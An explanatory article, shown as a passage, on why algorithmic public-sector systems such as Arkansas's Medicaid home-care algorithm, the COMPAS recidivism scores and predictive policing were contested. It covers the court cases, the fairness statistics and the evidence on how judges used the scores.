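# Why some AI applications hailed as beneficial were later contested or abandoned

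## What it means for an AI application to lose acceptance

Since the late 1990s, courts, police forces, welfare agencies and schools have handed parts of their decisions to software that scores, sorts or ranks people. Officials and vendors usually presented these systems as faster than a caseworker and less open to favouritism. Several of the best-known ones later faced lawsuits, critical studies, protests or a legal ban. They include scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, forecasts of where crime will happen, algorithms that pick out suspected welfare fraud, a formula that set school exam grades, and software that vendors sold as able to read emotion from a face. A system has undergone a reversal when people widely dispute, restrict or drop what its owners presented as a clear benefit. Some of these systems are machine-learning models trained on past records, and others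 are short sets of hand-written rules that most people would not now call artificial intelligence, but the disputes have been much alike.

In Arkansas, Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, pays for aides who help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Until the end of 2015, a nurse assessed each person and set their hours of care using professional judgement. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, from interRAI, an international network of health researchers. An assessor still asked questions, but hand-written rules, arranged like a flow chart, now used about 60 of the answers to put each person into a category that determined their hours. The change reduced care for 47% of participants, according to *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*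 (2016), a statement by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers sued over the cuts. Their client Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and bedridden with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, had her care cut from 46 hours a week to 35.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that one recipient asked for a return to human assessment, and nobody in the state could explain why the recipient's hours had fallen. At the federal trial in October 2016, Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who invented the algorithm, found that the state's software had put Jacobs in too mild a category. The system also misjudged the needs of people with cerebral palsy or diabetes, which came out only when the code was closely examined during litigation, according to the AI Now Institute's report *Litigating Algorithms* (2018). Fries later estimated that leaving out diabetes had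 hurt about 19% of recipients, though he considered it a choice between two versions of the algorithm, not an error. In May 2018 a state court barred the department from using RUGs for anyone until it had properly adopted the underlying rule.

### Repair, challenge, abandonment and return

After such a dispute, the owner may repair the system, keep it despite organised challenge, or abandon it. An abandoned application may return under another name, vendor or agency. Each of these outcomes has occurred in home care.

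In 2018 Missouri's Medicaid agency took the unusual step of publishing a draft of its new eligibility formula, and lawyers, care providers and technologists audited it. They projected that the draft would end benefits for more than half of the people then receiving care. The state revised the formula before using it, and the final version removed far fewer people, although some long-time recipients still lost their benefits, according to Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*. All three work at Upturn, a group that took part in the audit, and they regard even the revised formula as a way of rationing care out of public view.

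Nebraska has kept its system despite challenges to it. In July 2025 the state began using interRAI assessments to set funding for people with developmental disabilities. The Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026) covers 4,570 reassessments that the state had approved by May 2026, which moved 24% of people up at least one funding tier and 17% down. It describes the tool as consistent and well validated by international research, and concludes that the tool's results do not differ materially from those of the old one. That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because the report's own figures show that 77% of renewals left a person's tier unchanged under the old tool, compared with 53% under interRAI. Some of the gap may exist because everyone is now reassessed each year,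 whereas previously people were reassessed only when their planning team thought it necessary, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tool.

A disabled resident sued Nebraska in May 2026, according to Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities Backed by Four Nonprofits Sues State* (2026). On 31 August, the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services responded to families' concerns by promising an independent evaluation of the interRAI tool in *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation* (2026). Ohio and Indiana were meanwhile introducing the same tool, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026).

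Arkansas abandoned RUGs, but nurses did not regain their old role. Soon after the state court's May 2018 ruling, the federal Medicaid agency told the state that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reported. The department then readopted RUGs through an emergency rule, which a trial judge blocked. On 1 January 2019 it moved to another algorithm, the Arkansas Independent Assessment. Nurses from the company Optum asked the questions and software sorted people into tiers, according to the plaintiffs' complaint as described in *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas. The new system found 30% of people on the programme ineligible for any care, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. The lawyers sued again,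 this time because the state had cut people off before hearing their appeals. The state settled for $460,000 and agreed to change its practice, Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023) reported.

Whether the Arkansas case counts as an abandonment depends on the definition. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of them successful. They define abandonment as a decision by "actors with jurisdiction over the system" to stop developing, deploying or using it because of the harm it does or might do. In their account, abandonment ends that type of automation altogether, whereas repair improves a system and keeps it running.

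Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, drop the condition about harm and define abandonment as any organisational decision to stop building or using an AI system. They call a decision not to build a proposed system non-development. Their definition of abandonment and the narrower one both cover decisions made before deployment, but a company that shelves a half-built model because it has too little data or computing costs too much has abandoned it only under the wider definition. The wider definition is right for their purpose of finding out why AI projects stop.

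The harm-based definition fits a loss of acceptance better, but it is hard to apply because organisations do not always publish their real reasons. Johnson and colleagues worked from public material and suspect that shareholder pressure and financial forecasts played a part that they could not see. Arkansas is also a difficult case for them. The state gave up RUGs under legal pressure, without conceding that the method was harmful, and soon had another algorithm doing much the same job. This would count as an abandonment in a tally of named systems, but not in a tally of programmes in which software helps to decide who gets care.

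### Does it work, is it lawful, is it legitimate?

People who argue about these systems often treat three questions as one. The first is whether the system works, meaning it measures or predicts what its owners say it does. The second is whether it is lawful. The third is whether it is legitimate, meaning the people subject to it accept that the body using it has the right to make decisions this way.

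The Arkansas courts dealt almost entirely with narrow legal questions. In the federal case, *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, the judge found for Jacobs on her claim that the state had given inadequate notice of the change, but for the state on her claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards, meaning standards that a recipient could find out. The 2018 state ruling also rested on notice. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the public notice had not described the nature and significance of the new method. Neither ruling depended on whether the categories matched people's needs.

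So the department could fix the legal defect without changing its method. After the federal judgment, it rewrote its letters to recipients and kept using RUGs. The state's Supreme Court eventually held that the department had validly adopted the emergency rule, which used the same method, according to the legal database Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). A method can therefore become lawful without getting any better at measuring need. The AI Now Institute warned, based on cases like this, that lawyers will find it harder to win by arguing lack of notice as such systems become familiar.

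An AI application can be accurate and legal and still lack legitimacy. Parents may reject an accurate, legal ranking for school places if no one will explain it to them, yet accept a lottery, which measures nothing about their children, because they can see that nobody has rigged it.

Much of the evidence on why people accept decisions that go against them comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and the courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the authorities legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law. Their view of legitimacy depended more on whether they thought the procedure was fair, which researchers call procedural justice, than on whether they had come out ahead. People judged a procedure by whether they could put their side (voice), whether the official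 applied the rules evenly and on the facts (neutrality), and whether the official treated them with respect and had honest motives. A fair procedure should also give reasons and allow appeals, because people cannot check neutrality without reasons, and without an appeal they get to put their side too late or not at all. Tyler's evidence consists of people's own reports about dealings with other people, so it may not apply to software.

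In *Governing Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin tested what makes people see public decisions as legitimate. They gave survey respondents short descriptions of decisions, varying who or what decided, how important the decision was, what data was used and how many errors resulted. Human oversight of an algorithm raised its perceived legitimacy even where errors were likely, and the gain was largest for important decisions such as parole and health care. This is useful to agencies but a little worrying, because human oversight may make people accept a system that still gets many cases wrong.

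In 2022, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and Albert Meijer grouped challenges to the legitimacy of algorithmic decisions in government by stage. Citizens may object that they had no say in adopting a system (input), that nobody can understand or contest how it works (throughput), or that its results are bad (output). Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer argue that no single safeguard covers all three.

In Arkansas, recipients had grounds for complaint at every stage. The state's case was strongest on neutrality. Officials said the nurses' discretion had invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though recipients replied that the state had shown little evidence of this. The state's case was much weaker on voice, reasons and appeal. The visiting assessor no longer decided anything and could not explain the result. Of 196 people who appealed before the federal ruling, nine won, according to their lawyer,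 Kevin De Liban. Fries said he had advised the state to phase the system in and give staff some room to adjust its results, and that the state had ignored him.

He had less sympathy with the complaint that the algorithm was too complicated to follow. His washing machine was not simple either, he said, and at some point the public had to trust the experts. But the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean, while someone with 35 hours of care cannot similarly check whether 46 was the right number.

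### The arithmetic of a risk score

RUGs sorted people by their present condition, but many of the other disputed systems produce a risk score, which estimates how likely a person or place is to have a given outcome. Arguments about whether such a score works depend on a few quantities, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a court scores 1,000 people and flags the 200 with the highest scores. Over the next two years, 100 of the 1,000 reoffend, including 60 of those flagged.

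| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of the population that reoffends, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend, is 60 of 200, or 30%. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged, is 140 of 900, or 15.6%. The score misses 40 of the 100 reoffenders.

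A vendor could truthfully advertise this score as 82% accurate, since it sorts 820 of the 1,000 people correctly, though flagging nobody would be 90% accurate. A critic could use the same table to say, just as truthfully, that seven in ten flags are wrong, so a single percentage is not enough to judge the score.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose only 2% of a population reoffends and the score performs as before, catching 60% of reoffenders and wrongly flagging 15.6% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, it would flag 12 reoffenders and about 150 others, so its precision would drop to about 7%. Serious violence and large-scale fraud are rare, so systems that look for them tend to have low precision even when the underlying model is reasonably accurate.

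Somebody also chose the cut-off that flagged 200 people. With a stricter cut-off of 100, the court might catch 40 reoffenders and wrongly flag 60 other people. That would raise precision to 40% but miss 20 more reoffenders. Statistics alone can't settle which cut-off is better, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the people who bear the mistakes may weigh them differently from the agency.

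A score is calibrated if a given value corresponds to the same probability for every group, so that if 30% of the men with a score of 7 reoffend, about 30% of the women with a score of 7 do too. Calibration makes scores comparable across groups but does not make the groups' false positive rates equal.

These figures use arrest as a proxy for reoffending, because the court knows only whom the police arrested. If 30 of the 140 wrongly flagged people committed a crime without being caught, the table understates the score's accuracy. If the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, the table counts some people as reoffenders for offences that go unnoticed elsewhere. The score might then be a fair predictor of arrest but a poor predictor of crime. This is a question of validity, or whether a system measures what its owners say it measures, and further analysis of the same records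 cannot answer it.

In home care, the expected use of services stands in for need. The interRAI index that Nebraska uses estimates the resources a person is likely to require, relative to an average participant at 1.0. The AI Now Institute objected that many states borrow a tool built on another state's past data and carry over that state's underfunding. Osman and colleagues found that five states' eligibility algorithms gave significantly different results for the same person, although all five applied the same federal requirement, so they cannot all be valid measures of it. According to minutes the group obtained from Nebraska, consultants offered to adjust the eligibility formula so that a smaller share of current recipients would qualify, if the state wished, and one remarked that the idea of eligibility "being clear cut is a myth".

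## Recidivism scores, 1998 to 2026

A recidivism score estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Courts and prisons in the United States consult such scores when they decide whom to release before trial, how severely to sentence, whom to parole and how closely to supervise people afterwards. The best known come from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a product of Northpointe, now called Equivant. COMPAS dates from 1998 and has included a recidivism prediction since 2000. By early 2018 it had assessed more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

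### Why reformers wanted a number

Many early supporters of scoring wanted fewer people behind bars. American prisons held about 1.56 million people at the end of 2014, and 37% of them were Black, against 13% of the general population (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*). County jails held hundreds of thousands more, many of them held before trial because they could not pay cash bail, the deposit a court demands as security for a defendant's return. Bail hearings often last only minutes, and the outcome can depend on which judge is sitting.

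An actuarial score is calculated from what happened to earlier people with similar records, much as an insurer prices a policy. It seemed to help with both problems. A judge who could see that a defendant was low-risk might feel safe sending that person home, and two judges looking at the same defendant would at least start from the same number. In 1994 Virginia's legislature asked whether a score could be used to divert a quarter of the state's prison-bound nonviolent offenders to other punishments.

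Research supported the hope. Psychologists had compared statistical formulas with professional judgement since Paul Meehl's 1954 book, and Flores and colleagues regard it as settled that formulas predict reoffending better than professionals who rely on judgement alone. By 2016 judges in nine states were receiving scores at sentencing, according to *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. *Should Judges Be More Cautious About Risk Assessment Instruments?* (2018), an American Judges Association blog post, complained that some judges applied the tools so rigidly that the tools replaced judgement.

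### How COMPAS turns answers into a score

In Broward County, Florida, most people answer a COMPAS questionnaire when officers book them into jail. ProPublica counted 137 questions, which the defendant answers or staff fill in from criminal records. Some cover past arrests and convictions, while others cover whether a parent ever went to jail or how many of the person's friends use illegal drugs. No question is about race, though the answers to several are likely to vary with race and poverty.

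COMPAS combines the answers into a total for each of its scales. According to the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), there are 22 scales, and the two most widely used measure the risk of recidivism and of violent recidivism. COMPAS then converts each total into a score from 1 to 10 by ranking the person against a reference group. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. An 8 means that the person ranks in the eighth tenth of the reference group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula included education and employment, but it kept the calculation itself secret as its property.

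Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the outcome as a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Researchers count arrests as a proxy. In its 2009 study, Northpointe counted arrests that led to fingerprinting and a charge.

### The Broward County figures

ProPublica's reporters illustrated their investigation with two arrests. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, was charged with taking a child's unlocked bicycle and a scooter, together worth $80. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had previous convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. Any score that is right about six times in ten will produce pairs like this, so the case against COMPAS depends on results across many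 defendants.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), Larson, Mattu and colleagues used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records. A check of 400 cases suggested that just under 4% of the matches were wrong. Larson and colleagues counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets, some minor municipal offences and arrests for missing a court date. In the main comparison, which covered 7,214 people, they treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

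| | Black defendants | White defendants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 | 7,214 |
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% | 45% |
| Given a medium or high score | 59% | 35% | 46% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% | 61% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| Rearrested, but given a low score | 28% | 48% | 37% |

Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. Larson and colleagues repeated the test counting only scores of 8 and above as positive, and still found false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The score for violent crime was much less accurate for both groups, and only 20% of the people it flagged were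 arrested for a violent offence.

Northpointe disputed the conclusion but not the basic counts. In Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company maintains that its scales are equally accurate for Black and white defendants and that the correct statistics show no racial bias. It relied on the precision row of the table. To a judge, a medium or high score means about the same thing whatever the defendant's race, because around six in ten people with such scores will be rearrested. The company called the false positive rates "of no practical use" to people working in criminal justice. There is some logic to this, because a false positive rate is calculated from the people who turned out not to reoffend, and nobody knows who they are on the day of the hearing.

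Flores and colleagues reanalysed ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants and found the same pattern. Among people with low scores, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were rearrested. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high ones. COMPAS was therefore roughly calibrated, though it slightly understated the rearrest rate of Black defendants. They also measured how often a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. This happened 69% of the time for white defendants and 70% for Black defendants, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

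Some of their objections to ProPublica's method were stronger than others. They were right that the reporters had made too much of one borderline result, which suggested that a high score predicted reoffending less well for Black defendants than for white ones. The result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, even in a sample of more than 10,000. They also objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, so testing them on people awaiting trial was unfair. But Broward County itself gave those scales to people awaiting trial. If the objection holds, it is a stronger criticism of the county than of the journalists, and the county's use of the scales is an example of function creep, the spread of a system beyond its approved purpose.

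The data had another flaw that neither side noticed at the time. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein found an error in the reporters' two-year sample. They had correctly dropped people whom the county had scored too recently to follow for two years, but had kept those who reoffended. Correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, while the false positive rate barely changes. With a base rate of 36% and the same error rates, precision falls to about 52%, so roughly half of the medium and high scores would have been wrong.

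### Why the error rates could not match

ProPublica and Northpointe both described the same table accurately. Chouldechova showed that the two descriptions were linked by arithmetic that takes only a few steps.

Take a group of people and write p for its base rate. Write PPV for precision (the letters stand for positive predictive value), FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The score catches a share of the group equal to p × (1 − FNR). Precision fixes how many wrong flags accompany these correct ones, because for every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones. The wrong flags therefore make up p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV of the group. The false positive rate compares them with everyone who did not reoffend, who are 1 − p of the group. Dividing gives

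FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a precision of 0.6 and misses 35% of reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The last two terms are then 0.667 and 0.65 for both groups, and their product is 0.433. In a group where half the people reoffend, p/(1 − p) is 1, so the false positive rate is 43%. The score flags about 542 people in that group, including about 217 of the 500 who did not reoffend. In a group where 30% reoffend, p/(1 − p) is 0.43, so the false positive rate is 19%. There the score flags 325 people, including 130 of the 700 who did not reoffend.

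The designer could insist on equal error rates instead, but then precision has to differ. If the score wrongly flagged 19% of non-reoffenders and missed 35% of reoffenders in both groups, a flag would be right 78% of the time in the first group and 60% of the time in the second. A judge who knew that the same score meant different things for the two groups would have a reason to take race into account when reading it. In Broward County the reoffending rates were 51% and 39%, so a score with equal precision had to differ between the groups in at least one error rate.

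This result concerns a score with a cut-off, but giving judges the full scale does not avoid the problem, as Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered a probability score that is calibrated in each group and has the same average in both groups for reoffenders, and likewise for non-reoffenders. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p. That average also combines the reoffenders' average, x, and the non-reoffenders' average, y, so p = p·x + (1 − p)·y. If x and y are the same for both groups, this equation has only one solution for p, so the groups must have the same base rate. The one exception is perfect prediction, where every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, and no real score is close to that.

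The theorems do not establish which property a court should want. The philosopher Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. If he is right, there is no real trade-off. One good reason to doubt the measure is that it depends on who else is in the group. If the police began arresting many more low-risk white people, the false positive rate for white defendants would fall, although COMPAS would treat nobody differently. By contrast, the statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica consulted for its answer to Northpointe, said that a calibrated system could still be unfair from the defendant's point of view.

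I would put more weight on what the court does with the score.

Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high score brings the maximum penalty and a low score the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalties of two groups differ by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the gap between the groups' false positive rates. If a medium or high score added 12 months to a sentence, then at the Broward rates, Black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not be rearrested. If a high score instead brought drug treatment or help with finding work, as some federal probation scores are meant to do, the same gap in false positive rates would mean more help for Black defendants.

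Arrest is a weak proxy for crime, and neither theorem addresses this problem. COMPAS predicts rearrest, and Flores and colleagues concede that rearrest rates reflect the behaviour of both defendants and the criminal justice system. Researchers cannot use the Broward records to separate these two influences.

### Age, prior convictions and people on the internet

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College next challenged how much COMPAS added by comparing its predictions with those of people recruited online, most of whom presumably had no background in criminal justice. Participants read short descriptions of real Broward defendants, with details such as age, sex and criminal record, and guessed whether each would reoffend within two years. Their pooled guesses were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for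 COMPAS on the same defendants. Dressel and Farid then built a simple formula that used only age and the number of prior convictions, and it did about as well as COMPAS.

Researchers who work on risk assessment criticised the comparison with laypeople. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, objected that the study had "loaded the deck" in the participants' favour by giving them a short list of relevant facts and telling them after each guess whether they had been right. Judges almost never get such feedback, and real case files are full of details that have no bearing on risk.

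Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested the objection in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*. They repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants received no feedback. This is good evidence that the original tie between people and software depended a lot on how Dressel and Farid set up the task.

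The replication does not, however, show that COMPAS beats the two-variable formula. Equivant replied at the time that most of the 137 answers feed scales about a person's needs, and that only six inputs go into the risk score. That makes the result less surprising but hardly helps the company, because a court that wants a statistical prediction can apparently get one of similar quality from a formula that fits on a card and that a defence lawyer could check.

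### Loomis and the written warning

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the secrecy of the COMPAS formula in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had connected Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the trial judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score described a group rather than him, and that it improperly used his sex as a factor.

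In July 2016, two months after ProPublica's investigation appeared, the court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check the answers that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from relying on a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required every report containing a score to warn in writing that the formula is a trade secret, that the scores rest on group data, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had found that it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk. In 2017 the United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

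The ruling made the scores lawful in Wisconsin but did not settle whether they were any good. A judge who reads the warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, so it is not obvious how a judge should take them into account. The ruling changed very little for Loomis, who could correct a mistaken answer about his past but could not argue that the formula gave an answer too much weight.

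### What judges did with the scores

Reformers had expected judges to follow the scores and jail fewer people as a result. An early test was a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without cash bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson's study of more than a million criminal cases, found that judges changed how they set bail as soon as the law took effect. But the share of defendants released rose only a little, and that gain faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests rose slightly. After accounting for regional trends, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial gaps in detention.

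By then, Virginia had been using its own score in sentencing for years. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges there responded to the score by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they found no robust sign that reoffending fell. Part of the reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as risky.

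Youth is among the strongest predictors of rearrest, and Larson and colleagues found that in Broward County people under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a medium or high score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old. An accurate score can therefore conflict with the sentence a judge thinks just, and making the score more accurate will not remove that conflict.

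### Reformers and voters turn away

The movement that had promoted pretrial scores then split. In 2018 more than 100 civil rights and community groups signed a statement against using them. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that had spent years urging courts to adopt such tools, withdrew its support, saying that the data behind them reflected structural racism and that using them would deepen the inequality. The institute had come to doubt that arrest records could ever be a fair basis for deciding whom to release before trial, and no new finding about accuracy prompted the change.

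In November 2020, about 56% of California voters rejected a 2018 state law that would have abolished cash bail and had courts sort defendants by their estimated risk, releasing most of those with low scores. The bail industry, which stood to lose its business, had gathered enough signatures to put the law to a referendum as Proposition 25. Human Rights Watch and some other civil rights campaigners also opposed the law because they feared that the scores would keep just as many people in jail.

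The vote is poor evidence of what Californians thought about algorithms, since a person could vote no out of fear of crime, support for cash bail or distrust of the scores. It left cash bail in place and did not stop counties that already used risk scores from continuing. A state can end cash bail without making a score the deciding factor in its place, as Illinois did in 2023.

### The evidence in favour

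The best argument for scores starts with the many mistakes judges make. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors, examined several hundred thousand New York City bail decisions. Nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, so the study made use of the fact that some judges release far more people than others, even though cases are assigned to them more or less at random. It estimated that an algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% without increasing missed court dates. These estimates come from simulations in which the algorithm decides, so they show how much room there is for improvement, but they don't show what happens when a judge receives a score.

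In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. The other 10% did better, so forbidding all overrides would prevent some good decisions as well as bad ones.

Supporters cite New Jersey most often. In 2017 the state nearly eliminated cash bail and gave judges the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses nine facts about age and criminal history, requires no interview and has published weights. The number of people in jail awaiting trial was about 44% lower at the end of 2018 than at the end of 2015. How much the score contributed to this decline is unknown, because the state changed its bail rules at the same time and the jail population had begun to fall before either change took effect.

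Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the same score, which can isolate that share. In each case, chance determined whether the court official deciding on bail saw the score. In an early analysis published in 2023, Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues found that seeing it made little overall difference to the officials' decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. Members of the same team later found that the recommendations did not make decisions more accurate, and that following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the official's. The trial covered only one county and tested a published score that most officials would find unsurprising. Still, it is the most direct evidence on the question, and it supports neither the hope that scores would greatly reduce the number of people in jail nor the fear that they would greatly increase it.

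### California and Michigan in 2026

California's prisons still use COMPAS to assign recidivism scores, as they have for at least a decade, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI*, which reported on the state's 2026 inventory of high-risk automated systems.

On 1 December 2026, Michigan's Department of Corrections began piloting a new scoring system in selected men's prisons. It estimates the risk of future violence in custody, rather than rearrest after release, and helps to set a prisoner's security level. The state holds about 32,000 people at four general security levels, numbered I, II, IV and V. The level determines how freely a person can move, how closely staff watch them and whether they can take vocational or college courses, according to the department's announcement in WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. The nonprofit Recidiviz, which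 works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states, helped to develop the system.

Since the 1990s, the main argument for these scores has shifted from reducing the number of prisoners to making prisons safer. Michigan's announcement opens with a 77% national rise in assaults on prison staff between 2019 and 2024. CBS News reported 355 assaults on employees in Michigan's own prisons in 2025, up from 299 the year before, and the head of the officers' union had been asking the state to change how it classifies prisoners.

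The department expects the tool to predict violence about 30% more accurately. Cartwright's *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (2026) notes that the department has not explained how it calculated that figure, what information the tool uses, whether staff can override the tool or how it will be checked for bias. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) instead describes the goal as a 30% reduction in the risk of violence, which is a much bigger promise than better prediction. If the share of a tool's flags that were correct rose from 10% to 13%, its accuracy would have improved by 30%, but it might not prevent any assaults.

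In 2025 there were 355 assaults on staff and 527 on prisoners, together fewer than three for every 100 people in custody. At that rate, if the new tool caught 60% of the people who would be violent and wrongly flagged 16% of the rest, only about one in ten people it flagged would be violent. The other nine would face tighter restrictions and be offered fewer courses.

In *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?*, Knutsson (2026) reports that Recidiviz says the tool follows fixed rules and does not use AI to classify prisoners. That answers a worry about opaque machine learning, but prisoners have an older complaint about errors in their records. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform told the Daily Press about a young man who missed parole because the prison still listed him as a gang member years after he had left the gang. He was released only after staff reviewed his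 file. The new system updates continuously, so it might catch such errors sooner if somebody corrects the records it uses.

### Why the scores survived

Recidivism scores are still in use after a decade of organised challenge. One reason is that counties, state courts, parole boards and prisons each chose their own tools, so a defeat in one place left the others untouched. California's voters rejected scores for bail, for example, but the state's prisons went on using COMPAS.

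The alternatives were also unpopular. A court that drops its score still has to decide whom to release, and in most states it then relies on a judge's impression and cash bail, which critics of scoring disliked at least as much. A prison still has to assign every inmate a security level. The critics' most famous finding, the gap in false positive rates, could not show that the older methods were better, because any equally precise method of sorting the same defendants would also produce some gap.

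Their official role as advice also protected the scores. After *Loomis*, a court could answer most complaints by pointing out that the judge had made the decision. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia used the scores less over time, so the tools fell short of their promised benefits and probably did less harm than feared. Officials therefore had little reason to act.

People harmed by a score also had trouble proving it. When Arkansas cut Ethel Jacobs's home care, her family could at least compare her new hours with the old ones. But someone a judge keeps in jail after a high score cannot show that they would have stayed out of trouble, because they were not released.

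## Crime forecasting from 2008 to 2015: the models and the first trials

Courts and prisons score people after an arrest. From about 2008, some American police departments tried to use statistics earlier, to decide where to patrol and whom to watch before a crime took place. Promoters called this predictive policing. Some systems forecast where crime would happen, while others ranked people.

### What police chiefs hoped for

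The term "predictive policing" caught on when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, began working with federal officials on ways to forecast crime, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026). In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, paid seven agencies to develop forecasting models. In 2011 it backed working programmes in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, and the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, evaluated both.

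Some of the enthusiasm for crime forecasting came from retail. In 2009 Charlie Beck, who became the Los Angeles police chief that year, and Colleen McCue asked in the magazine *Police Chief* what officers could learn from Walmart and Amazon about fighting crime in a recession. Police budgets were shrinking, and supporters hoped to use a formula to find patterns that analysts missed and to allocate patrols more objectively than by habit or instinct. The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, described the method as a way to anticipate where crimes might occur.

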